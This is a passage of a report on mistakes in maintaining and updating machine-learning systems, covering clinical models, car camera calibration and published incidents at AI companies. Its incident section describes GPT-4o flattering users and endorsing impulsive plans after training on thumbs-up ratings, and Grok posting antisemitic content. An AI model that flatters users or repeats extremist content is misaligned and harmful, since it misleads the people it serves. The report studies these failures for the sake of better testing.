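Despite these dangers, retraining can improve a drifting model. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction from emergency triage* followed a model trained on data from 2016 and 2017 through the next six years. Compared with no retraining, retraining every six months raised the model's average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893 and its accuracy from 83.0 to 85.9 per cent. Retraining every three months brought no further gain. The paediatric emergency department described earlier also got better results from weekly retraining than from none. In the simulation by Adam and colleagues, yearly updates were clearly better than none as long as the labels were correct.

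Evidence from large health-record studies is more mixed. According to Ma and colleagues' review, one suicide-risk model stayed accurate over about 13 million later visits, and rebuilding it every year did not consistently improve it. Another was miscalibrated soon after it came into use, and a simple recalibration corrected the problem.

Studies that favour retraining mostly replay old records from patients whose care the model under test did not influence, so they cannot detect harm from feedback. The simulations that find harm assume that the feedback exists. To settle the matter, researchers would have to retrain models that staff are already using and compare the results with those of the unchanged versions. Few hospitals offer the opportunity. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, reviewed 56 models that had gone into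 clinical use and found that maintainers had updated only seven (13 per cent). At least six of those updates were simple, either a recalibration or the removal of an input.

Girish Nadkarni, who helped lead the study by Vaid and colleagues, says in the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* that predictive models need regular maintenance and an understanding of their context. He does not conclude that they are unreliable. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time in clinical settings* reports the study's advice to simulate the planned updating strategy at each hospital before introducing a model there. Such a simulation needs estimates of how often staff will act on the model's output and how well the treatment works. A hospital rarely knows either in advance, but it can try several values and see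 whether the preferred strategy changes.

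## What mistakes do maintainers make?

Maintainers attach wrong labels to data, mix up units, release the wrong file and skip checks when they are busy. These mistakes can go unnoticed for months because a model will compute an answer from almost any numbers in the right format. Wrong input may crash an ordinary program, but a machine-learning component usually keeps running and makes worse decisions.

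Most of the evidence comes from people who do this work. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 18 engineers who ran models in fields such as banking, advertising and self-driving cars. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) draws on seven focus groups, in which 37 participants from six organisations were asked to retrace particular incidents. *It Comes in Notebooks* (Shome, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 13 practitioners in Europe who had experience of putting models into service. All the participants were volunteers and could describe only mistakes that somebody had found. Their accounts are good evidence that a kind of mistake happens, but not of how common it is.

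A hypothetical update helps show where each mistake can occur. A hospital has a model that flags patients likely to deteriorate within a day, and a maintainer is retraining it on the past year's records.

### Collecting records and labels

The maintainer first has to label each past patient as having deteriorated or not. Suppose the labelling program marks everyone who left the ward within a day as recovered. Of the 1,000 patients in the test data, 40 left because they went to intensive care, so their labels are wrong. A new model trained on labels from the same program learns to classify such patients as safe, and the test scores those answers as correct. If the old model flags all 40, the test scores them as false alarms. The new model can therefore look four percentage points more accurate because it misses the sickest patients.

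Four of the engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed mentioned accidentally flipping labels, so that the model learned the opposite of the right answer. One described a large code change that added altered copies of the training examples with their labels flipped. A colleague noticed the mistake while reading the code. The engineer thought nothing else would have revealed it, since accuracy in service would have fallen only slightly, presumably because the flipped examples were only part of the data. At another company, junior analysts who labelled live data often disagreed with each other, and the company did not know how to settle the conflicts.

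The hospital's records also include the time at which a doctor asked the intensive-care team for advice. Doctors do this for patients who are already getting worse, so in old records the field predicts deterioration very well. When the model is in use, the field stays blank until a doctor has noticed the problem, so the model gives a low risk to the patients whom a warning would help most. Engineers call it data leakage when the training data contain information that the model won't have when it makes predictions.

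Leakage makes test results look better, and people rarely investigate good results. According to Shankar and colleagues, engineers typically discover it after release, once the model has made several wrong predictions. One interviewee's team ignored the delay between a prediction and its outcome, so it trained the model as if the correct answers were available immediately. Another team trained two linked models on the same portion of the data. The models were somewhat less accurate in service than in tests, but they did not fail in any obvious way.

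### Units, codes and missing values

Laboratories report creatinine in either micromoles per litre or milligrams per decilitre, and one milligram per decilitre equals about 88 micromoles per litre. Suppose the hospital's model learned from values in micromoles, where a healthy adult has about 80, and the laboratory's new software sends milligrams. For a patient with failing kidneys, the model now receives a value of 4 instead of 354. It treats this as an unusually low result and lowers its estimate of the patient's risk. Staff receive fewer warnings and might assume that fewer patients are seriously ill.

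A rule that creatinine must be above 20 would catch this error, but somebody has to think of it. Two of the seven groups in Leest and colleagues' study had written such rules, for example that a customer's age must be between 0 and 120. That rule rejects an age of 350 but accepts 35 for someone who is 53. Range checks also miss changes in the meaning of category codes. If admission code 2 used to mean "emergency" and now means "planned", every value is still valid, and the model adds the risk of an emergency to patients who came in for routine surgery.

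Maintainers can also remove records by mistake. One participant's team combined two tables, applied some filters, and noticed a few months later that one filter had excluded a quarter of the data. Checking individual values might not have revealed the problem, because the remaining records may all have been correct. Data integrity problems were the main kind of failure in six of the seven groups. In one of them, a team spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the software that loaded the source data.

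Once the data are in order, the maintainer must make sure the live system prepares them the same way the training program does. Maintainers usually develop a model in a notebook, a document that lets them run a few lines of code at a time and see the result below. Someone then rewrites the code as a script that runs automatically. Two practitioners interviewed by Shome and colleagues complained of having to keep two versions of the same file, one for development and one for automatic runs. Such copies can become inconsistent.

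For example, many patients have no creatinine result. The notebook fills the gap with 80, a typical value, but the script fills it with 0. If the model adds 0.1 to the log-odds for every 10 micromoles, using 0 instead of 80 lowers the log-odds by 0.8, and a patient whose risk should be 20 per cent gets 10 per cent. Both figures are believable, and nobody looking at one patient's screen could tell which is right. Shankar and colleagues' interviewees described similar faults. In one case a fill-in value was corrupted, and in another the maintainer of a language model forgot to remove apostrophes from the text.

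Shome and colleagues suggest that such errors appear when code moves out of a notebook because nobody watches the automated version. A person working in a notebook sees a table after each step and may notice a strange column. Once the code is automated, the team has to write checks to replace that person's attention. The researchers call this postponed work "oversight debt" and argue that even tidy notebook code creates it. Their explanation is an interpretation of a small number of interviews, but it implies that a team should set aside time for writing new checks as well as for cleaning up the code.

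### Testing and releasing the model

A new model's test result is easy to misread. Seven of the 18 engineers in Shankar and colleagues' study recalled bugs that arose because people on the same team evaluated models differently. On one team, every engineer had their own copy of the evaluation notebook with a few changes. Suppose one engineer leaves out patients who stayed less than a day and another includes them. If short stays are easy to predict, the second engineer gets a higher accuracy from the same model. If the first engineer then tests the old model and the second tests the new one, the new model can look better even when it isn't.

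Even a careful tester can mistake luck for a better model. If a maintainer tests 20 equally good models, each with a true accuracy of 85 per cent, on 500 patients each, the luckiest may score about 88. The effect is usually smaller when all the models are tested on the same patients, because they tend to fail on the same difficult cases. Several interviewees said that engineers try many ideas, keep what works and then think of a reason why it worked. A plausible reason makes it harder to recognise a lucky result.

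To release the chosen model, the maintainer picks a file from a folder that also holds the old model and the rejected candidates. All of them take the same inputs and return a number between 0 and 1, so the system will run any of them. Staff still receive a believable list of patients if the maintainer picks the wrong file, or installs the right model but leaves the old threshold in place.

In two of the groups that Leest and colleagues studied, teams set alerts to catch thresholds that had become outdated as the model improved. A participant in another group pointed out that a wrong setting can be a technically valid change. The system then behaves normally but takes the wrong action. There are also many settings to get wrong. One banking participant estimated that the team had about a hundred times as many decision rules as models.

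Checks could catch some of these mistakes, but they take time. Shankar and colleagues found that reviewers could not keep up with changes to the shared evaluation code, so engineers copied it and edited their own versions. Some interviewees thought code review was hardly worth the effort because it caught only minor errors. Yet a reviewer found the flipped labels, which the engineer said no later test would have caught. A team that judges reviews by how often they find something will undervalue them if serious errors are rare.

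One of Shome and colleagues' interviewees described a more expensive shortcut. To save time on coordination, a team chose not to tell the operations staff about development decisions. A change to a database query then caused data errors. The system kept running, but the errors gradually made the model less accurate and affected business decisions. The interviewee said the damage could have been close to millions of euros. Afterwards the team set up automatic alerts for such errors.

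### Ignored alerts and forgotten repairs

Frequent false alarms can lead maintainers to ignore alerts. Suppose the hospital monitors 100 inputs, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm on any day. If the alarms are independent, there will be at least one on about 63 per cent of days. An engineer in Shankar and colleagues' study ignored most alerts and estimated that about 90 per cent needed no immediate action. Ignoring most alerts is reasonable on an ordinary day, but it also means that a real warning gets little attention.

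A group in Leest and colleagues' study reduced false alarms by acting only when several signals changed together, such as more missing values in an input and a shift in the predictions. If two independent signals each have a 1 per cent daily false-alarm rate, both will go off by chance on one day in 10,000. But a fault that changes only one of them no longer raises an alert.

Many teams have less monitoring than this. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025). Most preferred automated monitoring, but many still checked by hand because automatic tools were too complicated or did not suit their system. The paper also summarises an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most models in production had no monitoring. A user may be the first to notice a fault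 in such a model. One participant in Leest and colleagues' study described coworkers as the team's monitoring tool.

When someone reports a problem, the maintainer may fix it quickly without documenting the fix. Suppose one ward's thermometers read half a degree too low, so the maintainer adds a line of code that raises that ward's temperatures by 0.5. A year later, the ward buys accurate thermometers, but the code still adds 0.5. The model therefore receives 38.1 for a patient at 37.6 degrees and treats it as a fever. The error is hard to spot because every temperature is plausible for a hospital. By then a new maintainer has taken over and doesn't know that the line exists, and the engineer who installed the thermometers had no reason to ask about it.

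Seven of Shankar and colleagues' interviewees complained about undocumented knowledge. One said that nobody touched parts of a working system because the main developer had left the company. Another had several old, poorly documented models and no clear idea of what the models should be doing. A maintainer who does not know how a model normally behaves is unlikely to notice that a repair has gone out of date.

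Records help only if people can connect them to the fault. Only two of Leest and colleagues' seven groups had a diagram showing how data flowed from the source tables to the model. With such a diagram, a team could see at once which filter had caused a fall in the number of samples. In another group, the system recorded every version of its settings, but nothing automatically compared the dates of changes with the dates of alerts, so a person had to search the records for the change that would explain a sudden shift.

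### A camera behind a new windscreen

In a car, the maintainer may be a repair technician who never sees the model. Many cars have a camera behind the windscreen that detects lane markings and other vehicles for driver-assistance features such as lane-departure warning and automatic braking. The software uses the camera's direction to calculate where objects are on the road. Replacing the windscreen can change that direction slightly, so the technician then has to calibrate the camera. In a common method, the technician places a printed target at an exact distance from the car, and the software uses it to calculate the camera's true direction.

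A small error in the angle becomes a large error far ahead of the car:

$$\text{offset} = \text{distance} \times \tan(\text{angle})$$

An error of 1 degree shifts an object sideways by about 0.17 metres at a distance of 10 metres, and by 0.87 metres at 50 metres. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on either side, so the error at 50 metres is as large as the gap between the car and the lane marking. The picture remains sharp and the model still finds the markings, so neither shows that the positions are wrong.

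The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tested this on a Honda Civic in 2017. When its staff turned the camera 0.4 degrees to the left, the car misjudged the distance to the lane line by 6 inches (15 centimetres) on one side and 15 inches (38 centimetres) on the other, according to an account carried by FYGI. The formula gives an error of 35 centimetres at 50 metres, which is close to the larger figure. But turning the camera should shift both lines by the same amount at any one distance, so something else must have contributed. In the same account, an IIHS engineer said calibration could still make a camera in a misaligned bracket work as intended.

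FenderBender's *ADAS calibrations*, an article in a trade magazine for repairers, describes an IIHS test in which automatic braking failed because the technician had not followed the manufacturer's calibration instructions. The instructions required the car to be an exact distance from the target, but the technician estimated the distance by eye. In Reason's terms, this is probably a violation, although a technician who did not know that the distance mattered would have made a mistake.

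A more recent test compared good and bad calibrations on a 2024 Nissan Altima. Ascential Technologies (2025) reports that after poor calibrations, the car failed important criteria for lane-departure warning, forward-collision warning, and automatic braking for vehicles and pedestrians. Autobody News' *Testing indicates ADAS may also drift or need calibration after normal use* describes pictures of the car hitting a target vehicle and a pedestrian dummy. Ascential makes testing equipment and owns the company that commissioned the test, so it has an interest in the result. Some of the calibrations were deliberately poor, done with misaligned sensors or in unsuitable surroundings. The test shows how badly a car can behave after a faulty calibration, but it did not measure how often repair shops produce one.

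The make of a replacement windscreen may matter less than how well the technician does the work. In 2018, a Canadian laboratory ran 150 tests on a Subaru Outback and a Honda CR-V to compare original windscreens with equivalent ones from other makers. Canadian Underwriter's *What this study says about replacing windshields for vehicles with driver assist* quotes a statement by Belron that the replacement had little or no effect on automatic braking or lane-departure warning. Belron sells replacement windscreens, so it also has an interest, but the finding fits the IIHS engineer's view that calibration can correct for small differences.

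Drivers' reports suggest that many repairs leave problems. IIHS's *Crash avoidance features improve safety but complicate repairs* (2023) describes a survey of nearly 500 American drivers whose front crash prevention, blind-spot detection or driver-assistance cameras had needed a repair. About half reported problems with the feature afterwards. The share was about two thirds when the repair included a new windscreen, nearly three quarters after crash damage, and less than half for other repairs.

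Drivers whose repair had included a calibration reported more problems than those whose repair had not, and IIHS takes this as a sign that repairers struggle with the procedure. Calibration can require a large space, special training and expensive equipment, and manufacturers often update the software. *Consumer experiences with crash avoidance feature repairs* (Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the survey, also reports that problems were more common after work by independent repairers than by dealers, though both calibrated about equally often. This suggests a difference in how well they did the work, but it could also reflect differences in the cars and the damage, because the survey did not assign repairs to shops at random.

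These figures do not measure how often technicians make mistakes. An owner may blame the calibration for a fault that the crash caused. But if a camera makes the car brake slightly too late, the owner has nothing to report until there is an emergency. Technicians also have more opportunities to make mistakes than before. In the United States, 35 per cent of repair estimates now include at least one calibration, nearly nine percentage points more than a year earlier, according to claims data reported by GoAuto.

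### How often do these mistakes happen?

Calculating an error rate requires counts of how often maintainers do a task and how often they do it wrongly. The practitioner studies were not designed to collect these counts. In Naveed and colleagues' survey, 70 per cent of participants had encountered problems in systems that were running, but this is a share of people, and the problems included slow responses and security violations as well as poor predictions. Hobbs's figure for aircraft engineers who had signed off unfinished work is also a share of people, so an engineer who did this once in a career counts the same as one who does it every week.

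Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, propose applying human reliability analysis to AI systems. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power use this method to estimate the probability that a person will get a task wrong. The method may carry over, but the probabilities from those industries cannot simply be copied, because choosing which records to train on differs with every update, while a task like tightening a bolt is much the same every time. Two competent people may also disagree about whether a particular choice of records was an error.

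Working conditions also differ. An aircraft mechanic typically has a licence, written instructions and a second person who inspects critical work, and published error rates for mechanics reflect all of these. A hospital data team may have none of them. Some of a mechanic's errors later show up as visible defects, but a mislabelled training set may never be noticed, so a count of known errors would miss a larger share of the data team's mistakes. A mechanic's mistake usually affects one aircraft at a time, while a wrong unit of measurement in the hospital's data affects every patient, so the same error rate would mean a different risk.

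The share of faulty updates depends heavily on the missing error rate, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an update involves eight tasks in which a maintainer could slip, and the errors are independent. If the chance of an error in each task is 1 in 1,000, about 0.8 per cent of updates contain at least one. At 1 in 100 the share is 8 per cent, and at 1 in 10 it is 57 per cent. A team that updates its model monthly would release a faulty version about once in ten years at the lowest error rate, once a year at the middle rate and every other month at the highest.

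In the meantime, teams have to rely on judgement. *The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, adapts a method from car manufacturing to the development of machine-learning models. For each step, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release, a team lists what could go wrong and rates how severe it would be, how often it is likely to occur and how hard it would be to detect. The team then multiplies the three ratings to get a priority number. On scales of 1 to 10, flipped labels might get 8 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 9 for difficulty of detection, which gives 144. If the occurrence rating should have been 4, the product would be 288, which could move flipped labels from the middle of the list to the top.

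A team could improve on such guesses by recording every update and every error it later finds. That would give only a minimum, since it leaves out the errors nobody has found. To estimate the rest, the team could plant known faults in a copy of the system, such as a changed unit of measurement or a few hundred flipped labels, and count how many the maintainers catch. If they catch 6 of 10 planted faults and have found 12 real ones, the total number of real faults is probably nearer 20, provided the planted faults are about as hard to find as the real ones.

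## What have recorded failures after updates shown?

In five of six well-documented incidents between 2021 and 2026, users noticed the fault before any automated test detected it, although several of the updates had gone through extensive checks. The companies responsible were a car maker, a web-traffic company and three chatbot makers. They published dates, causes and repairs, so their accounts are more precise than practitioners' recollections in interviews.

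### Faults that appeared within hours

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a software update to owners testing an early version of its Full Self-Driving system. By the next morning, some reported that their cars warned of collisions or braked for no reason. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed with the American road-safety regulator, traces the fault to two computer chips that lost contact. This could happen when a parked car woke from a mode in which one of the chips sleeps. The neural networks on that chip then processed the camera video less consistently than they should have. As a result, the system sometimes calculated a negative speed for another vehicle, presumably meaning that the vehicle seemed to be approaching.

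Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. It switched off collision warning and automatic braking on the others or restored an earlier version of the software. Its engineers could reproduce the fault at will by Sunday evening, and they began sending out a corrected version on Monday morning after testing overnight. The fault therefore lasted about a day and a half at most, but some owners spent part of that time without automatic braking. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. It did not explain in the filing what the update was for or which tests the update had passed.

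All 11,728 cars in the recall had the faulty software, and Tesla received 39 reports, about one for every 300 cars. So few reports were enough to reveal the fault because a driver can hardly mistake sudden braking on an open road for normal behaviour.

An automated test was the first to detect a fault at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors. A machine-learning model there scores every request, and website owners use the scores to block bots. The model's inputs are listed in a file that a database query rebuilds every five minutes, because bots change their tactics quickly. On 18 November 2025, as Cloudflare (2025) explains, engineers changed the database's permissions to control access more precisely. The change did what they wanted, but the query could now also see a second set of tables and listed inputs more than once. The file grew to more than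 200 inputs, the most that the traffic software could handle. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled, but the model normally uses about 60 inputs, so it must have more than tripled.)

Servers with the newer version of the traffic software failed when they read the bad file, and visitors to many websites saw error pages. The failure was less obvious on servers with the older version, which kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Websites that blocked bots would therefore have turned away many human visitors too.

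The test detected the problem at 11:31 UTC, within about ten minutes of the first failures, but the engineers needed two more hours to find the cause. They first suspected an attack, because the network kept recovering and failing again. This happened because the permissions had changed on only part of the database, so each new file was good or bad depending on where the query ran. The gradual change made the cause harder to recognise, whereas staggered upgrades in Grampian had helped researchers find the cause of a fault. At 14:30 the engineers installed an earlier, correct file and most traffic recovered. The last services returned to normal at 17:06.

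The Cloudflare outage was an unforeseen effect of an intended change, but two latent errors made it possible. Whoever wrote the query had assumed that it would return results from only one database, and the newer traffic software crashed on an oversized file instead of rejecting it.

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories in public posts. According to the explanation quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI had updated some code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and the update unexpectedly brought back outdated instructions. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that these instructions made Grok draw on existing posts by X users, including extremist ones. The code was live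 for 16 hours. xAI froze Grok's account, removed the old code, restructured the system and published its new system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation.

By this account, a maintainer had performed a task wrongly. But a few days earlier, xAI had also deliberately changed Grok's public instructions to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Elon Musk, who owns xAI, attributed the failure at the time to Grok being too compliant with users' requests. To separate these causes, somebody would have to run the system with each change alone.

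### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company wanted the model to make better use of feedback and ChatGPT's memory, and to learn from fresher data. But the new version flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. One Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026).

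OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks in unusual detail. The company tested the model on sets of questions about mathematics, coding and general conversation. Experienced staff talked with it to see whether its behaviour felt right. Safety tests looked mainly for ways a malicious user could do harm. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users.

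The model generally did well on the question sets, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were not specifically checking for flattery, and none of the tests used to decide on a release measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

The update's training had used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal, a score used in training to encourage some answers over others. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.58. At 50 per cent,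 the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.65.

The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the model's sycophancy because, like the training, it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and then score well when they rate it again. OpenAI had an independent standard to test against, its published rules for model behaviour. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that these rules contain a section against sycophancy.

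OpenAI watched early reactions for two days and by Sunday 27 April was sure that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took around 24 hours. According to Fortune, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator compared what he said were the system prompts from before and after the rollback, and found differences that could explain the behaviour. But because OpenAI had edited the prompt to reduce the flattery, the two versions would differ whether or not the original wording had contributed to it.

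The testers' doubts look more convincing now than they could have before the release, just as the anaesthetists in Reason's account judged the same care differently once they knew the outcome. Expert testers may well feel that many updates are slightly off, including harmless ones, and OpenAI has not published how often this happens. The incident is good evidence that such doubts can be right, but one case can't establish how often a company should let them stop a release.

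### Complaints that looked like normal variation

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was giving worse answers. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and only began investigating in late August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate faults, with overlapping dates, in the systems that run the model.

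From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version that could handle much longer texts. At first, this affected 0.8 per cent of the model's requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they distributed work between servers, which unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, the share reached 16 per cent. Anthropic released a fix on 4 September, but it took until 18 September to reach every platform.

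On 25 August, a faulty configuration change on some servers began to cause Thai or Chinese characters to appear in English answers and obvious errors to appear in code. Anthropic found the cause and reversed the change on 2 September.

The most complicated fault concerned how Claude chooses its next token (a word or part of a word). The model calculates a probability for every possible token, and the program picks at random among the most likely ones. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the program sometimes dropped the most likely token on one type of chip, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they corrected what they believed to be the root cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, the software that translates their code for the chip. The program began dropping the most likely token again with some models. Whether the bug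 appeared depended on unrelated operations and even on whether debugging tools were running, so the same request could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic reversed the change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September.

The routing error and the misconfiguration were tasks performed wrongly. The compiler fault was more mixed, because the engineers improved the code as they intended but wrongly thought they no longer needed the workaround. Removing it did harm, whereas in the earlier hospital example the harm came from leaving a forgotten thermometer correction in place.

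Before each release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, staff tried the model themselves, and a small group of users received the change first. Anthropic gives several reasons why these checks missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the benchmark scores barely moved. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which something had gone wrong. Each fault also had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other.

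The routing error was also hard to measure because it affected such a small share of requests. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the model normally answers 80 per cent of them correctly. If 0.8 per cent of the questions go to a wrong server and only half of those get correct answers, the score falls by about 0.2 percentage points. Chance alone can easily move it by a full point. A user who sends 50 messages, however, has a 33 per cent chance that at least one will go to the wrong server, if each is routed independently. In reality, follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so the fault affected fewer people but gave them many bad answers in a row. About 30 per cent of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had at least one message misrouted while the fault lasted.

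About six months later, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to three changes the company made in March and April 2026 to the software and settings around the model.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default for how much the model reasons before it answers, because some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse answers and much shorter waits for most tasks, but it misjudged how much users would mind the loss of quality. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. The company reversed the change on 7 April.

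A change to Claude Code on 26 March contained a programming error, which Anthropic corrected on 10 April. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation for use in later steps. To make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for over an hour, Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once, when the session resumed. Instead, the program deleted it again at every later turn. The model went on editing files with less and less information about why it had made the previous edits, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff had not caught the error. After it was discovered, Anthropic gave the faulty code and related code to its newest model to review, and that model found the error, though the previous model did not.

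On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to its model's system prompt to make a new version less long-winded. It limited the model to 25 words between actions and, in most cases, 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. After complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt one at a time to find the effect of each. One test showed a 3 per cent drop with the instruction in place, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

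The three changes affected different users at different times, so their combined effect again looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems at first, partly because staff were using different versions of the program from the public, according to InfoQ (2026). InfoQ also describes an independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files by Stella Laurenzo, who found that the model had shifted from researching a problem before editing towards editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms match closely. This is the only one of the six incidents in which someone outside the company measured the change in such detail.

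### What exposed the faults

| Incident | Kind of failure | What exposed it first | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2021 | Task performed wrongly | Drivers' reports | About a day and a half |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Unforeseen effect | Users' reactions, after doubts among testers | About five days |
| Grok, 2025 | Task performed wrongly, by xAI's account | Public posts | 16 hours |
| Claude, 2025 | Both | Users' complaints | One to six weeks |
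| Cloudflare, 2025 | Both | An automated test | About three hours for most traffic |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Both | Users' complaints | Four days to five weeks |

The failure at Cloudflare was easy for a test to detect because much of the network had stopped working, and an error page is wrong whatever the visitor asked for. Detecting a bad answer from a language model requires some standard for what a good one would have been. A test that caught the zeros from Cloudflare's older software would have been a better comparison with the faults in Claude, but Cloudflare does not report one.

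The Tesla fault occurred only after the car woke from a sleep mode, and Claude's reasoning was deleted only after a programming session had been idle for an hour. A test that starts with a fresh system each time would miss both faults. Thousands of users create these conditions in ordinary use by leaving cars parked and sessions open.

How quickly an organisation responded depended more on how clear the complaints were than on how many there were. Tesla responded after 39 reports and a few hours. Anthropic received complaints for weeks in 2025 before it opened an investigation, since people complain about chatbots all the time and a worse answer can look like bad luck. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with a server change it had made that day.

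The earliest warning in any of the six cases came from the judgement of staff testing GPT-4o, who had doubts before its release. But they could not name the problem, and the company had numbers that conflicted with their doubts. In 2026, Anthropic's staff had no early suspicion of a problem, partly because they were using a different version of the product.

### When a fault has no clear end

In all six incidents, the company could identify particular changes and reverse or correct them. Another problem, at OpenAI, developed over several versions of its models, which increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, when users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in tone. A safety researcher who had noticed several mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word "goblin"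 in their investigation. They found that its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the model's release, but the increase did not seem alarming.

The increase was larger with a later version, GPT-5.4, and the investigators traced it to ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 per cent of all answers but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy answers mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other answers did. The reward signal for this personality had unintentionally favoured metaphors with such creatures. The pattern then spread to answers without the personality, probably in part because OpenAI used some of the model's own answers as training data, a feedback loop of the kind Taori and Hashimoto studied.

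OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5, which used the words even more, so the company added an instruction against them to its programming tool. This was purely an unforeseen effect, and mostly harmless. It took about four months to trace, even though counting a word is far easier than measuring flattery or poor reasoning. A rollback would not have helped much, because use of the words had grown over several generations of models.

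In October 2026, OpenAI released an update to GPT-6 Luna, the model for ChatGPT's free users, even though its own tests had shown that the new version was worse in some ways. OpenAI had changed the model to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the one from three weeks earlier on all six measures that OpenAI used, though fewer than the model it had offered in August. Its score on a set of difficult health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100, and its score on a mental health test fell from 51.73 to 48.68. OpenAI gives a standard error of about 0.97 for the new mental health score. If the old score has the same standard error, chance alone would be unlikely to produce so large a drop. OpenAI published these results on the day of the release, so it knew about the regression and accepted it, and better tests would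 not have prevented it.

It can also be unclear whether a repair has worked. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing. The recall was a software correction, which Waymo said every car had already received by 17 November. On 6 November 2026, the American road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Most of the reported incidents had occurred after the correction. That is a reason for concern, but it does not prove that the correction failed, because nearly a year had passed since then and Waymo may have driven more miles in that time than before. To judge the repair, the regulator would need the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus. Waymo's recall filing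 mentioned no collisions.

### What the published accounts leave out

Companies can often choose which failures to describe. Tesla had to file its report under American regulations, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Cloudflare chose to publish theirs. Anthropic said in 2025 that it does not usually share so much technical detail, but did so because the faults were extensive and complex. OpenAI had not announced the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. If users had not noticed anything, OpenAI would probably not have published an account of it.

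A company also has an interest in how people understand its failures. Blaming outdated code is less embarrassing for xAI than blaming an instruction it had recently written on purpose. Its explanation may still be true, but outsiders have little to check it against. Even careful official records can conflict. On 12 September 2025, Anthropic stated in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it saw no ongoing issues. According to its post-mortem, the fix for the routing error was still being rolled out to some platforms at that time.

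Published incidents include almost no failures that are hard for users to notice. If a hospital model slightly underestimates risk because of a wrong unit, it does not prompt thousands of angry posts, and the patients do not know that a model was involved. The published incidents come mostly from products with a very large number of users, who can compare their experiences in public, so they don't show that users would find the faults in a system that serves 40 clinicians.

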